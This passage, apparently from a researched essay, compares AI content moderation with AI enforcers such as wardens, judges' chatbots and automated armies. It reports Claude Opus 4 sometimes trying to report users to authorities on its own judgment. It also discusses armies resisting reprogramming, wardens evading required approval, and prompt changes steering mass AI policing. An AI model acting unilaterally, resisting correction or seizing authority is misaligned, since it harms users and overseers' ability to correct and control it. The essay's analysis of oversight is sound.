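| Overall threats to humanity | "minimize" became "prioritize actions that reduce" | 0.413 | 0.033 |
| Long-term risks for humanity | "minimize" became "prioritize actions that reduce" | 0.337 | 0.016 |

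Disagreement about the torture rule fell under the new wording to the equivalent of one eleven-to-one split in every 15 conversations. Seven people compared the old and new wordings, and for each rule in the table, most of them saw no substantial change in meaning.

The first three changes look substantial, though, because each turns a duty into a prohibition. Nearly every ordinary reply complies with the new version, since a reply about spreadsheets, for example, doesn't promote torture, even though it does nothing to oppose it. The interpreters may agree more because the rule now requires less. Meta could likewise have made its nudity rule much clearer by dropping the exception for breast cancer awareness. He and colleagues acknowledge that greater agreement doesn't guarantee that a rule still means what its author intended.

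### When principles conflict

Principles can conflict, so a model that interprets each one correctly may still have to choose between them. In the Al-Shifa video case, for example, Meta's ban on showing internal organs conflicted with its aim of letting people condemn abuses.

Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, measured how people and models make such choices. They used two datasets, one from Anthropic and one called PKU-SafeRLHF, in which people had picked the better or safer of two chatbot replies. For each pair, they asked GPT-4o which reply each of 21 principles favoured. The principles conflicted in 15–20% of pairs. In the rest, the principles either agreed or favoured neither reply.

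Buyl and colleagues call a choice arbitrary if it goes against principles that all agree. When the principles agreed, people chose arbitrarily in 28.9% of cases in Anthropic's data and 14.4% in the other dataset. GPT-4o did so in less than 1% of these cases in both datasets.

These figures overstate how well GPT-4o followed the principles because, as Buyl and colleagues point out, it was checking its choices against its own view of them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which didn't have this advantage, went against the principles in 9.3% and 6.9% of cases. It is also harsh to call the human annotators "arbitrary", because the researchers applied the 21 principles afterwards, and Anthropic had largely let its annotators use their own intuitions about harm.

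The results for conflicting principles are more useful. Buyl and colleagues calculated how often each annotator or model sided with one principle over another, then used those rates to rank the principles. They measured how much two rankings differed by the share of principle pairs that appeared in opposite order. Identical rankings score 0%, and two random rankings would average 50%.

| Model | Difference from people's ranking, Anthropic's data | Difference from people's ranking, PKU-SafeRLHF |
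|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.1% | 25.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36.6% | 22.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 52.8% | 16.1% |

On Anthropic's data, DeepSeek's ranking of principles was no closer to the human annotators' ranking than a random one. The annotators gave high priority to rejecting cruelty and avoiding racism, and low priority to protecting free speech. The three models mostly put democracy, human rights and respect for non-Western views near the top. A model that ranks principles differently from these annotators is not necessarily wrong, since neither the models nor the annotators had instructions on which principle should take priority.

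Training on people's choices did not reliably pass on their priorities. Buyl and colleagues trained reward models, which score replies, on human choices, and the models' priority rankings differed from people's by only 14–21%. They then used the reward models to train two small chatbots, whose rankings still differed from people's by roughly 42–72%, about as much as before training. Larger models might learn more, but an agency that labels thousands of examples to teach an enforcer its priorities should check whether the enforcer has learned them.

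### Judges who ask chatbots

Some American judges already consult language models about what words mean. According to *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026), Judge Kevin Newsom used ChatGPT to test the meaning of "landscaping" and "physically restrained". In an animal-cruelty case, Joshua Deahl, a judge on the D.C. Court of Appeals, asked ChatGPT whether leaving a dog in a car for more than an hour in heat of about 37 °C would harm it.

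Supporters argue that a model comes closer to how most people read a text than a judge with a dictionary does. They also think it leaves judges less freedom to choose the dictionary that suits them. Their argument resembles the one for incorruptible enforcers, although here a human judge still makes the decision.

*Prompting from the bench* (2025) tested whether models answer legal questions well enough for judges to rely on them. The models' answers were not robust, and they correlated at best moderately with people's answers to similar questions. Newer models would probably do better. But ordinary readers often disagree on the hardest legal questions, such as whether a ban on vehicles in a park covers an ambulance, and a judge who asks a model for a single answer may not learn of that disagreement.

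Other researchers want to train or instruct AI systems to reason more like lawyers. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) proposes adapting methods of legal interpretation to guide these systems' decisions. The experiments by He and colleagues suggest that such methods can make decisions more consistent, but someone still has to choose which method to use.

### What carries over from moderation

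O'Keefe et al. imagine a prison warden who punishes a disrespectful prisoner by withholding medicine, which permanently damages the prisoner's eyesight. The prisoner could sue a human warden, but an AI warden is not a "person" under the relevant statute, and if the state is immune from lawsuits, the prisoner may have no remedy. They therefore want the law to keep AI agents out of such jobs unless the agents rigorously obey it.

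Suppose a state installs an AI warden designed to follow the law. The US Constitution forbids prison officials from being deliberately indifferent to a prisoner's "serious medical needs". When a prisoner reports slightly blurred vision, the system has to decide whether the need is serious before any court has considered the case. If it decides that the need is not serious, every prison with the same system will probably turn away similar prisoners, whereas a human warden with the same opinion would affect only one prison.

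Whoever configured the system controls much of that decision, perhaps without realising it. The decision could depend on a sentence in the prompt, how contractors labelled old medical complaints, or the threshold for calling a doctor. A content classifier can fill a gap in the rules in the same way, so this part of the evidence from moderation applies to the warden.

The four-part test for policymaking by interpretation also applies to other AI systems that enforce rules, but the organizations using them may not have written those rules. Meta writes its own rules, so if it knowingly keeps its software's reading, that reading becomes Meta's policy. A prison service didn't write the Constitution, so even if it adopts the warden's reading of "serious", that reading doesn't become the lawmakers' choice. But a court can rule that a prison service has read the law wrongly, as a Dutch court did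 with the student grants office.

Governments also want to influence how models interpret principles. In *Who Writes the AI Constitution?*, McMullan and Frazier (2026) describe a broad effort by the US federal government to dictate the values in AI models through executive orders, purchasing rules and other means. They warn that regulating the content of documents like Claude's constitution raises First Amendment problems.

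*The Enlightened Absolutists* proposes an outside board of five to seven members that could delay an Anthropic model by 90 days. The essay cites Meta's Oversight Board as an example of an outside body with contractual powers, and says Anthropic must not be able to fire the enforcer or rewrite the contract alone. Meta's experience shows that this protection is incomplete, since Meta has reportedly discussed letting the Board's funding lapse. Unlike the Oversight Board, which reverses decisions one post at a time, the proposed board could delay a whole system.

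### Where the comparison fails

Moderation involves milder sanctions than prison does. Meta can restore a post, although the breast cancer picture came back too late for its campaign. The prisoner's eyesight can't be restored, so an error rate that is tolerable for posts could be unacceptable in a prison, even if the software interprets its rules equally well in both.

A moderation system also chooses from a short list of actions, such as removing a post or adding a label, while an agent can do things that nobody listed. A paper by He and colleagues cites a report from Anthropic that Claude Opus 4 sometimes tried to report users to the authorities when it detected "egregiously immoral" behaviour, although Anthropic had not explicitly programmed it to do so. Razeghi argues that tests based on fixed answers can miss such behaviour, because a model in use produces its own responses and may ask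 a question or refuse instead. A test of an AI warden would need to let it act in a simulated prison, whereas a test of a classifier can often just compare labels.

The greatest difference is how easily the owner can overrule the system. Meta can raise a threshold or switch off a classifier, and the software cannot prevent it. That control protects against misreadings of the rules, even if Meta is sometimes slow to use it. In an automated army, the same control could let one person carry out a coup. Shulman therefore argues that such an army must also resist illegal attempts to reprogram it. It would then have to interpret the rules about who may change it, and a wrong reading could lock out the people entitled to correct it.

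### Having power and wanting it

The evidence from moderation supports the claim that AI enforcers have interpretive power, but not the claim that they seek that power or use it for themselves. Instagram's classifier gained nothing by removing the breast cancer picture, and Meta's software gained nothing by leaving deepfakes up. Where investigators found an explanation, it was something such as training data, a reviewer's mistake or the company's settings. None of the moderation cases needs to be explained by the software having its own aims.

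The second claim needs different evidence. Suppose the AI warden had to get a doctor's approval for some decisions, but the rules were often unclear about which ones. If it kept concluding that it needed no approval, even when its instructions and training favoured asking, one might suspect it of protecting its own authority. The broad readings that He and colleagues found are not evidence of this, since the models had nothing to gain from them. Claude Opus 4's reports to the authorities are not good evidence either, because although the model acted on its own judgment of what was immoral, it tried to hand the matter to people rather than keep control of it.

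Evidence from moderation doesn't rule out such motives in other AI systems. A classifier that scores one post at a time has little opportunity to pursue an aim, so its record is a poor guide to how an agent would behave if it planned for weeks and could use government computers.

An AI with no ambitions of its own could still be used to serve someone else's. Anyone who wants to corrupt a thousand police officers has to persuade many of them, and any of them might report the attempt. If a thousand copies of one system did the officers' work, persuading the person who writes the prompt may be enough. The change to the prompt might also look innocent, because a new sentence about what counts as a "threat" could expose a whole group of protesters to arrest without ordering the system to break any law.

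Software has an advantage here, because an auditor can keep every version of the prompt and run the same case through each one. O'Keefe et al. want governments to test agents for obedience to law before giving them dangerous jobs. Those tests should include cases on which careful readers of the law disagree, and testers should report how the agent decides them. If the tests included only clear cases, two AI police forces could get perfect scores even though one would arrest the protesters and the other would let them march.
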